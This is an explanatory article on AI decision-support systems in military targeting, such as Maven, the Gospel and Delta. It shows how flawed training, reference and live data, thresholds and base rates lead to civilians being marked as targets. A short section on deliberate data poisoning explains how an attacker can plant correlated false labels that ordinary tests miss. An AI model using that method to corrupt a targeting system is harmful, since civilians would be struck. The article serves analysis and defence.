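# Reliance on AI decision support in military decisions when the data is flawed

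## Military decision-support systems and the data they use

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and make recommendations to a human, who decides. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance and war games, and for choosing what to attack. In targeting, an AI-DSS may pick out a vehicle in a drone video, predict where an enemy unit will move, propose a building as a target or suggest a weapon to use against it.

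Decision-support software dates from the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). The older systems follow rules that people wrote in advance. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same figures. Machine-learning systems instead derive their rules from examples. They can therefore handle material for which nobody could write the rules, such as video, but their mistakes depend on the examples, and people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that calling the software "support" presumes that it helps.

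Unlike an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), an autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force without further human action once someone has switched it on. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. If an AI-DSS makes the same mistake, someone must believe the output and act on it before it causes harm. A single machine can operate on either side of this distinction. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself.

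### From collection to strike

Military doctrines divide the targeting process in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense these versions into four phases (setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result) and place most present and near-future uses of AI-DSS in the last three. A hypothetical case shows the steps in more detail. An armed group may be storing rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town.

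The process starts with collection. A drone films trucks arriving at a warehouse at night, a satellite photographs the yard, and listening posts pick up phone calls nearby. In the fusion step, software matches these reports by place and time and links them to the warehouse on a map, along with anything the military already has on file about the address. In the classification step, an image model compares the footage with patterns it has learned and returns the label "rocket store". In the nomination step, the software adds the warehouse to a list of proposed targets, perhaps with a rank and a suggested munition. Wood and colleagues rightly treat intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses of AI, because nomination proposes an attack on the building while the earlier steps only describe it.

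People then review the proposal. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), describe an analyst who must independently examine the basis of a suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer who approves the target, and an operational commander who decides whether to strike. Such a review can catch a flour warehouse wrongly listed as a target, but it is unlikely to catch a rocket store that never reached the list, because nobody is looking at it. Blanchard and Bruun make the related point that target-ranking software influences which potential targets its user sees.

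The commander also has to check the strike against international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- Distinction allows attacks on military objectives, on fighters and on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on nobody and nothing else.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
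- Precautions in attack, which Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out, are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, including verifying the target.

Before approving a strike on the warehouse, the commander needs to know what is inside and who lives next door. Much of that information may come from the same software that proposed the strike.

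If the commander approves, a unit carries out the strike. In the last step, assessment, analysts again use software to study new images and see what the attack destroyed. They add their findings to the files. In practice the steps overlap and repeat, and a damage report can start the next round of nominations.

### How a classifier marks a target

The image model in this chain is a classifier, a program that sorts what it receives into categories. Developers build it from examples, each labelled with an answer such as "rocket store" or "ordinary warehouse". During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. Given new footage, it returns a score for "rocket store", such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the footage fits the learned pattern for that label more closely, but a score of 0.83 does not necessarily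 mean that the building has an 83 per cent chance of being a rocket store.

Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system marks a building. With a threshold of 0.8 the warehouse goes on the list, and with 0.9 it stays off. If the warehouse holds flour and the system marks it, that is a false positive, a civilian or civilian object wrongly marked as a military target. If it holds rockets and the system doesn't mark it, that is a false negative, a real military target that the system misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which error to risk more, usually before anyone knows about this warehouse.

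A performance figure may cover only one of the two errors a detection system can make, which are missing a target and marking something that isn't one. In August 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that an automated detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of all targets in real time, according to the defence publisher Janes. By that figure, the system misses 30 of every 100 targets. The figure does not show how many tractors and civilian vans the system wrongly marks as targets.

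### Training data, reference data and live input

A false positive at the warehouse can have quite different origins, depending on which data contained the flaw.

Training data are the examples from which a model learned, usually with labels. Suppose that most pictures labelled "rocket store" showed covered trucks in the yard, because they came from a campaign in which the enemy moved its rockets that way. The classifier may then have learned to respond to covered trucks, and so give a high score to a warehouse that holds flour delivered in covered trucks. Sharper cameras and newer maps would not help, since the footage and map of the warehouse are already correct. The classifier would make the same mistake at other flour depots with covered trucks outside. It may also miss rockets in an underground car park if its examples never included any there.

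Reference data are stored records that a system consults in use, such as a target database. This time the classifier is well trained and gives the warehouse a low score, but the database lists the address as an ammunition depot. That was true six years ago, but the armed group has since left and a food charity has moved in. Fusion attaches the old entry to the building, and the entry alone is enough to put it on the list. Somebody has to correct the record, because retraining the classifier would not change the result. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps had missed such a change of use at the school in Minab, Iran, that an American missile struck in February 2026.

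Live input means the current sensor readings, messages or reports fed to a system in use. Suppose the classifier and the database are both sound, and a real rocket store stands one street away from the flour warehouse. The classifier correctly recognises rockets in the drone's footage, but the drone's position reading is off by eighty metres, so the software places them at the warehouse. This one bad reading produces a false positive at the warehouse and a false negative at the real store. A second drone might expose this error within minutes, but in the example of the covered trucks it would only confirm what the first one saw.

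In each case, the analyst may see the same thing on the screen, a warehouse marked as a target. One kind of data can also become another. An assessment after the strike may record "rocket store destroyed" even though nobody has examined the rubble. That entry then becomes reference data, and if developers later use it to train a model, it also becomes a label.

### Maven, the Gospel and Delta

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System for the US military. The system grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage. According to Klare, in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It could list targets by type, rank them by importance, and propose which unit should strike with which munition. After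 an attack, it could take in damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The US military uses Maven in every combatant command (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO announced the purchase of its own version in April 2025. Poland has since signed a contract for Maven (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

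The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is an Israeli system that covers buildings and other physical objects, while a separate database, Lavender, covers people. The IDF first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. The IDF says the system combines separate datasets and suggests to an analyst which objects are more likely to be linked to an armed group. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, relays a stronger description, in which the software turns intelligence into "actionable targets" for brigades and divisions much faster than human analysts can.

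The IDF calls the claim that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false". Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, accepts that a human signs off on each strike but argues that this means little when approval takes seconds. The IDF also says the tools work only with sources that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. It presents this as a safeguard, but it also means that an analyst's earlier categorisation error can enter the tool as established fact.

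Delta is Ukraine's shared system for battlefield data, and commanders at all levels use it. A volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, began it in 2016 and the defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Delta runs in the cloud, displays enemy movements and helps units coordinate, according to *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* from NATO's communications agency, NCIA. Much of that is display and messaging, but Delta also has a component that helps identify and target Russian equipment, according to Janes, which cites Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister. This component most clearly makes Delta an AI-DSS.

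Other countries also want Delta. Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system*, reports that the first should receive it in 2027. That country will be Germany, under a letter of intent that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026). The arrangement does not give Germany access to Ukraine's combat data, so German forces would have to supply their own records and sensor feeds. Delta's performance in Ukraine is therefore only a partial guide to how well it will work for them.

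### Speed, coverage and accuracy

Armed forces hope above all that AI will help them decide faster than their opponents. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, as Klare reports. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Armed forces also hope to examine more of the data they collect. Drones, satellites and intercepts produce more material than analysts can look at, and software can go through all of it and pass on the small part that seems to matter.

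Supporters of decision-support software argue that it can make analysis more accurate because it applies the same procedure to the first and last videos of a shift. It can also show an analyst a conflicting source that a tired person would have missed. Some commentators cited by Blanchard and Bruun expect it to improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure around a target. The IDF says its tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error.

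There is much less evidence that these systems are accurate than that they are fast. The count of 13,000 includes any strikes on the wrong buildings, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Klare writes that the White House claimed all of those targets were legitimate, while The New York Times and other media reported that civilian facilities had been destroyed. The IDF's statement gives no error rate for the Gospel, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including the Gospel, relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

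Ben Daniel adds that greater precision becomes an argument for striking more often, an objection that would hold even if each strike did become more accurate. In a hypothetical example, if the share of wrong strikes fell from 10 to 5 per cent while the number of strikes rose from 1,000 to 4,000, the number of wrong strikes would double from 100 to 200.

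## How flaws in training data become wrong recommendations

A short formula describes how a classifier fits itself to its labels. For each example i, let x_i stand for the data about it (the pixels of a picture, say, or a person's phone records), y_i for its label, and f(x_i) for the model's score. A loss function, L, measures how far the score lies from the label. Training looks for the parameters, the model's internal numbers, that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

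(1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

This formula uses the label whether or not it is correct. If an analyst has labelled a flour depot "rocket store", training pushes the model towards calling it a rocket store, just as it would if the label were right.

### Random and systematic label errors

Wrong labels do much more damage when the mislabelled examples have something in common. In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 people, 1,000 are labelled "fighter" and 9,000 "civilian", but 150 of those labelled "fighter" are civilians.

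Suppose a clerk mistyped the codes of 150 civilians at random, so that they were labelled "fighter". They are teachers, farmers and shopkeepers, and their records look just like those of the 9,000 people labelled "civilian". If the model cannot tell the members of a group apart, it has to give them all the same score, p. If a share q of the group is labelled "fighter", the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best score here is therefore 150 out of 9,150, or about 0.016, which is far below any sensible threshold. Random errors can still do harm if there are very many of them, or if a large model memorises individual examples, but the correct labels mostly outweigh them.

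Suppose instead that the 150 are rescue workers whom analysts took for fighters because they carry radios, drive at night and reach the site of a strike within minutes. Another 50 rescue workers in the training set are labelled correctly. The model can recognise this group because its members behave alike, and 150 of its 200 members are labelled "fighter", so the best score for a rescue worker is now 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the system will repeat the analysts' mistake without any malfunction, marking every rescue worker who fits the pattern, including people who were never in the training data.

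A routine test would probably miss this. Developers usually hold back part of the labelled data, perhaps a fifth, and check the finished model against it. Here the test set would contain 200 people labelled "fighter", 30 of them rescue workers, and 10 more rescue workers labelled "civilian". Suppose the model marks all 170 real fighters and all 40 rescue workers as fighters, and nobody else.

| | Judged by the labels | In reality |
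|---|---|---|
| People marked | 210 | 210 |
| Fighters among them | 200 | 170 |
| Civilians among them | 10 | 40 |
| Precision | 95% | 81% |

The test counts 30 of the 40 false positives as successes. It would also steer developers away from a better model. A model that marked only the 170 real fighters would make no mistakes, but the test would record 30 missed "fighters", against 10 errors for the flawed model. To find the problem, somebody has to check a sample of the labels against evidence that the original analysts did not use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, makes the general point that testers depend on data as much as models do, so poor data can spoil the test as well as the system.

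Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, had trouble getting images labelled well from the start. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, told The Wire China that the project first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images they were meant to label. Several companies then took over, with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversaw part of the project, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says problems persist.

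Paying for more labellers and double-checking can fix some of this, because it dilutes nearly random errors, such as a bored volunteer clicking on the wrong vehicle. But rescue workers will still be mislabelled as fighters if every labeller follows the same instructions about what a fighter looks like.

### Proxy features

The radios and night drives in this example are proxy features, traits that correlate with being a lawful target but do not make a person one. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, contrasts them with features that determine a person's legal status, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Even a uniform is a proxy, because it only indicates membership in the enemy's armed forces, which is what makes a soldier a lawful target. It works well as a proxy in wars where armies require soldiers to wear uniforms and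 civilians don't wear them.

Where fighters dress like everyone else, software has to identify them by combining many weaker signs. In an illustration by Wolf, a person who shows all ten signs on a list has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the armed group. If one sign is missing, the chance falls to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on the sign. Israel's Lavender database reportedly learned such signs from the records of known militants.

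A model learns to use any trait that lowers its average loss in training, even if nobody chose that trait by hand. Wolf describes training data in which most of the targets belong to ethnic group A and most of the civilians to group B. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 fighters belong to A, but only 100 of 1,000 civilians do. A model that used only ethnicity would get 90 per cent of the labels right. In a town where everybody belongs to A, the same model would label every civilian a fighter. Deleting the ethnicity column does not reliably fix this, because clothing, dialect or home district may carry the same information.

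Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, warns on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that a system might classify all civilian men as combatants for similar reasons. She also suggests that if fighters misuse one ambulance, a system could classify all ambulances as legitimate targets. Whether that would happen depends on the rest of the data. One misused ambulance among a thousand ordinary ones would barely change how the model scores ambulances. But if the training data contain only three ambulances, and all three carried fighters, nothing in the data would lead the model to score the next one differently.

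Image classifiers also learn proxies, and in their case researchers can measure the effect. The standard public test for recognising vehicles by radar is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles taken with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. Modern networks score about 99 per cent on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained and tested a network on the frames. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because the ground around each type of vehicle was distinctive enough to identify it. Researchers had noticed this as early as 2004, but MSTAR is still the main benchmark.

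The network scored 98.5 per cent with the vehicle alone, nearly as well as with the full image, so the images contain enough information about the vehicle for a high score. But a score of 99 per cent cannot show whether a network used the vehicle or the field around it.

Shaya then used a newer collection of radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes. A network trained on two simple scenes correctly classified 96.8 per cent of new images from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent of images from three other scenes. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

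The background explains only part of the drop. The performance of the network that was shown only the vehicles also fell in the new scenes, from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent, so the vehicles themselves must have looked different there.

### Gaps in coverage and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. It can cause errors even when all the labels are correct and the model has learned sensible features, because the average loss in training covers only the examples that developers had. If a kind of image is missing from those examples, the model's performance on it does not affect the loss.

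The best-known military example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in December 2021, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned from the data of a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data", not the algorithm.

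That test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which change made performance worse. Shaya isolated the angle by training networks on radar images taken from some angles above the horizon and testing them at others, with the same number of training images each time. Networks trained on a single angle got 83 to 89 per cent right at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away.

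Adding more training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. With one, two and three angles, accuracy at a gap of 15 degrees was 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 per cent respectively. Adding angles can even waste effort, because images from a distant angle replace images from a useful one. Shaya did not test whether much more data at every angle would change this.

Armed forces often can't collect the images missing from their training data. While a carmaker can send out cars to film more pedestrians in the rain, an air force can't choose the angles at which an opponent parks its missile launchers. Developers therefore generate artificial images, known as synthetic data, which can fill gaps. But simulated radar images still differ from real ones, so adding them may create a new mismatch between the training data and real conditions.

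#### Why the confidence stays high

A typical classifier's confidence scores add up to 1 across the categories it was trained on, whatever the picture shows. If those categories are "tank", "truck" and "launcher", it has to label a tractor as one of them. The scores show which of these categories fits best, and one can fit much better than the others and still be wrong.

Shaya produced this kind of error on purpose. He trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten other types at only one, then tested it at the angle where the ten were missing. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised only 9.0 per cent of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4 per cent when *no* type had training images at the test angle. The network had probably learned to associate the look of the test angle with the 30 types it had seen there. It assigned 89.5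 per cent of the images of the missing types to one of those 30. Because it recognised the 30 fairly well, a user would have had little reason to distrust it.

A system can do better if its developers let it decline to answer. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a civilian classifier that gives no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. On 311 images from a data set recorded with an instrumented bicycle, its performance on minivans dropped noticeably, mostly because the share it declined to classify rose from 2.4 to 25.0 per cent. It still did well on three other common types of vehicle.

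This is encouraging, but roadside pictures of cars are only a mild change for a model trained on cars. A confidence threshold works only if confidence falls when the model is wrong, and in the Air Force test it did not fall. For radar, Shaya proposes a safer rule that does not use the model's confidence. The software can compare the angle of each image with the angles in its library and pass the image to an analyst whenever the difference is large.

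Opponents can also deliberately make conditions differ from the training data. Russian forces in Ukraine have painted bold stripes on military trucks to confuse image recognition, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Todd Humphreys, the laboratory's director, points out that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. A person would probably notice such a truck easily.

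### Maven from the desert to the snow

Early accounts of Maven's accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts it at about 80 per cent for recognising people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of the detections were wrong when special forces used Maven in Somalia. Both accounts may be right, since the places differed and "accuracy" can mean several things.

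Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the software in the Somali trials processed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it marked far too many things. The analysts soon stopped using it. After someone from the project helped them adjust it, the software detected a person hiding in bushes during a live operation, whom none of the analysts had seen.

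In a 2024 comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting. The training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and Maven's accuracy fell in other surroundings.

Manson has since told The Wire China that the algorithms' accuracy dropped to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain their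 models. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent began to recover.

The flaw could be fixed, but only with images from the war itself, which nobody could have before it began. A force that relies on AI for speed in the opening days of a war will have its least suitable training data at that time. The US military has been collecting images of Chinese ships since 2023 to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. Its software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, although Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want.

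Smaller shifts are easier to handle. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) had noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed. They worked with the developers, who improved it quickly during a repeating 90-day cycle of development and exercises. Such fixes depend on soldiers noticing the decline, which is easier in an exercise because the organisers know what the targets are.

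Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the corps, gave a more favourable account in 2021. He said that a process that could take five hours took one hour with AI, and that AI made target identification more accurate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. This is compatible with the 60 per cent figure, because people working with software can be more accurate than the software alone. Manson adds that the project long lacked a baseline for human accuracy, and that its supporters thought it unfair to compare the software with people anyway, because software can search areas that no team of analysts could cover.

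The 60 per cent figure describes an older version of Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) states that the system's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. However, that assessment mainly measured efficiency, finding that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war.

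#### A European test from 2026

A newer test of other software suggests that the problem persists. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) asked whether armed forces could use freely available detectors trained on civilian pictures. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies, tried eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames that could not have been in the detectors' training data. The frames came from military sites in France and Norway and showed tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people, some of them small or half hidden by trees.

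The task was fairly easy in one respect, because the detectors only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle" and not distinguish a tank from a van. Even so, the best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. Average precision rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. It isn't the share of correct answers, so the figure is not comparable with Maven's 60 per cent.

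Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. The best detector's score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent on aerial views and fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent on ground views. No detector scored above 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

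The team's figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. A detection counted only if its outline closely matched the one drawn by human annotators, which included gun barrels. Detectors trained on civilian pictures sometimes found a vehicle but lost points because they outlined it without the barrel. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effects of viewpoint and place are hard to separate. The team tested compact detectors that can run in real time, not the largest vision models of 2026, so the results don't show the limit of what AI can recognise.

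### Recommendations that become labels

Training can continue after a system enters service. If developers use the system's past output as new training data, they can reinforce its earlier errors.

In the example of the rescue workers, 150 of the 200 in the training set were labeled "fighter", which gave them a score of 0.75. Suppose the system labels another 100 rescue workers as fighters and a human reviewer accepts 90 of those labels. The developers add all 100 decisions to the training data and retrain the model. Now 240 of 300 rescue workers are labeled "fighter", and the score rises to 0.80. Another round with the same acceptance rate raises it to 0.825, and in the long run it approaches 0.90. The score then measures how often reviewers accept the system's labels. The model's higher confidence may also lead reviewers to accept even more of them.

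The same loop can also repair the model. If the reviewer had looked into each case and accepted only 20 of the 100, then 170 out of 300 would carry the label. The score would fall to 0.57, below the 0.7 threshold, and the system would stop marking rescue workers. This repair depends on reviewers bringing in their own evidence, because if they mostly look at the score and agree, their decisions give the model no new information.

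Maven has some elements of such a loop. CSIS describes an interface that lets users confirm or reject the labels Maven's AI produces. Kraus reports that one officer in Manson's book recalls approving its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If developers used such approvals as training labels, those labels might be unreliable, though this account doesn't show that they did so or that the officer was wrong to accept the conclusions.

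Reviewers also never see the rocket stores that the system misses, so feedback produces no new labels for them. After several rounds, the model may be much better at detecting the kind of target it already finds but no better at detecting the kind it misses. Developers can counter this by sending reviewers a random sample of sites the system did not mark.

Kapusta and colleagues conclude that the military has to monitor and retest systems that continue to learn, because such a system can come to differ from the version that passed its tests. Viveros Álvarez likewise distrusts any advertised success rate for software that changes with its data. She also warns that developers who train a model on synthetic data from another model may not know what errors the older model introduced.

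### Deliberate poisoning

The flaws described so far can arise by accident. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something false. Kapusta and colleagues distinguish this from deceiving a finished system with misleading input, which is what the striped trucks are meant to do. Repainting a truck affects the images in which it appears, whereas poisoned training data affect the model itself, so the error is present wherever the armed forces install that model.

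Poisoning works through the same formula as an honest mistake, since training treats a malicious label like any other, but the attacker chooses the error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, so an attacker will want the false examples to share a trait, as the rescue workers did. If the error concerns only a rare situation, the model can still do well in ordinary tests because its average accuracy hardly changes.

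Armed forces are exposed to sabotage wherever they rely on data that outsiders can influence, such as pictures from the internet or labels from a chain of contractors. Records of where each example came from would help investigators trace a problem, whether it was deliberate or accidental. The Air Force program and Maven in the snow both failed without an attacker, so an unexplained error in a targeting system is weak evidence of sabotage.

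### Language models in decision support

Decision-support systems now use large language models as well as image recognition. In Maven, according to CSIS, the language models answer questions in ordinary language, work with uploaded documents, and help develop courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections from the image models for patterns over time.

A language model is trained with the same kind of formula, where x_i is a stretch of text and y_i is the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The label is whatever the writer wrote, so the model is trained to reproduce a false statement that many websites repeat, just as it would be with a wrong label on a rescue worker. Developers then train the model further on answers that people or other programs have rated. This removes many errors, but the ratings are labels too, and a rater who does not know the facts may prefer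 the answer that sounds better.

Image models for military use often learn from collections built for that purpose, while language models learn from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. Nobody can fully audit all that text. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. Software can search the text for duplicates or forbidden material, but it cannot check every claim about, for example, what sort of building an armed group uses to store rockets. The military user may not be able to look at the text at all, because it belongs to the company that built the model.

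Errors are also harder to see in a language model's output than in an image model's. When an image model marks a truck as a launcher, it draws a box around the truck, and an analyst can look inside the box. A language model returns sentences, which can mix unsupported claims with facts. Suppose an analyst uploads ten reports about the warehouse from the earlier example and asks what it contains. The reports mention guards and night deliveries but not the contents. The model might answer that the site "is consistent with rocket storage" because its training text often mentions guards and night deliveries together with weapons. That phrase would appear in the same paragraph and tone as facts from the reports. The unsupported inference comes from training, even though the uploaded reports, which are reference data, may be entirely correct.

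A 2025 US Air Force exercise gives some idea of how much checking fluent output may need, although its AI tools were not necessarily language models. The task was to plan strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Not all of the ten would have worked. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, not counting the time someone needs to find the plans that fail.

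The effect on real targeting is disputed. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, and cites an unnamed official in Manson's book who credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed. It gives no error rate for the models. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the increase was from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, and cites Manson's view that the ability to verify targets is eroding. The dispute can't be settled without error rates.

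Language models can also make an earlier error look better supported. Suppose the image model wrongly treats covered trucks as a sign of rockets and flags the flour warehouse on 40 different nights. A language model that summarizes the detections may report "a sustained pattern of weapons deliveries over six weeks". This is a fair summary of the detections, but all 40 come from the same classifier error, so they do not confirm each other. To discover this, an analyst would have to review footage from several of those nights, which takes much longer than reading the summary.

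## Scores, thresholds and base rates in systems that rate people

A target list can be unreliable even if the labels are accurate and the features are sensible. If a system rates a whole population and fighters make up only a small part of it, even a low error rate among civilians can put thousands of them on the list.

### From a score to a list

Like the warehouse classifier, a system that rates people marks everyone whose score is above a threshold. Fighters score higher than civilians on average, but the two groups' scores overlap. A fighter who avoids phones may score low, and a civilian who shares a flat with a fighter may score high. Lowering the threshold within the range where the scores overlap marks more people from both groups.

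The table gives three thresholds for a hypothetical population of one million adults, 20,000 of them fighters.

| Threshold | Share of fighters marked | Share of civilians marked | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 12,000 | 980 | 92% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 19,000 | 29,400 | 39% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 1,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians. Only about one in twenty of those added is a fighter, because most of the fighters were already on the list and hundreds of thousands of civilians were not. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate".

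### How the base rate changes precision

Precision, the share of marked people who really are fighters, depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of fighters in the population. The detection rate, d, is the share of fighters whom the system marks, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of civilians whom it marks. In a population of N people, the system marks N × b × d fighters and N × (1 − b) × f civilians. Dividing the marked fighters by everyone marked gives

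precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The base rate b is 0.02. At the middle threshold, the detection rate d is 0.9 and the false positive rate f is 0.01, so the system marks 18,000 of the 20,000 fighters and 9,800 of the 980,000 civilians. Of the 27,800 people marked, 18,000 are fighters, a precision of about 65 per cent.

Now suppose that only 5,000 of the million adults are fighters. The same system with the same threshold marks 4,500 fighters and 9,950 civilians, and precision falls to about 31 per cent. Most of the people on the list are civilians, although the system is as good as before at telling a fighter from a civilian.

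A laboratory test can easily hide the effect of a low base rate on precision. If developers test the system on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, b is 0.5 and precision comes out at 99 per cent. To predict precision in use, they need to know the share of fighters in the real population, which an army at war can at best estimate. That share also falls as fighters die, flee or surrender, so running the system again at the same threshold produces a list with a larger share of civilians.

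### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a score of 90 is a calibrated probability, 90 out of 100 people with that score are fighters. A system can rank people well without being calibrated. If developers halved every score and the threshold, the list would stay the same, but a person who had scored 90 would now score 45.

The mix of people in the training data is a common reason scores are too high. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and among every 100 people who score 90 there are 90 fighters and 10 civilians. They then apply it to the population with 20,000 fighters, where there are 49 civilians for each fighter. For every 90 fighters who score 90, about 490 civilians will now have the same score. The chance that a person with that score is a fighter is 90 out of 580, or about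 16 per cent. Developers can correct for this if they know the real base rate.

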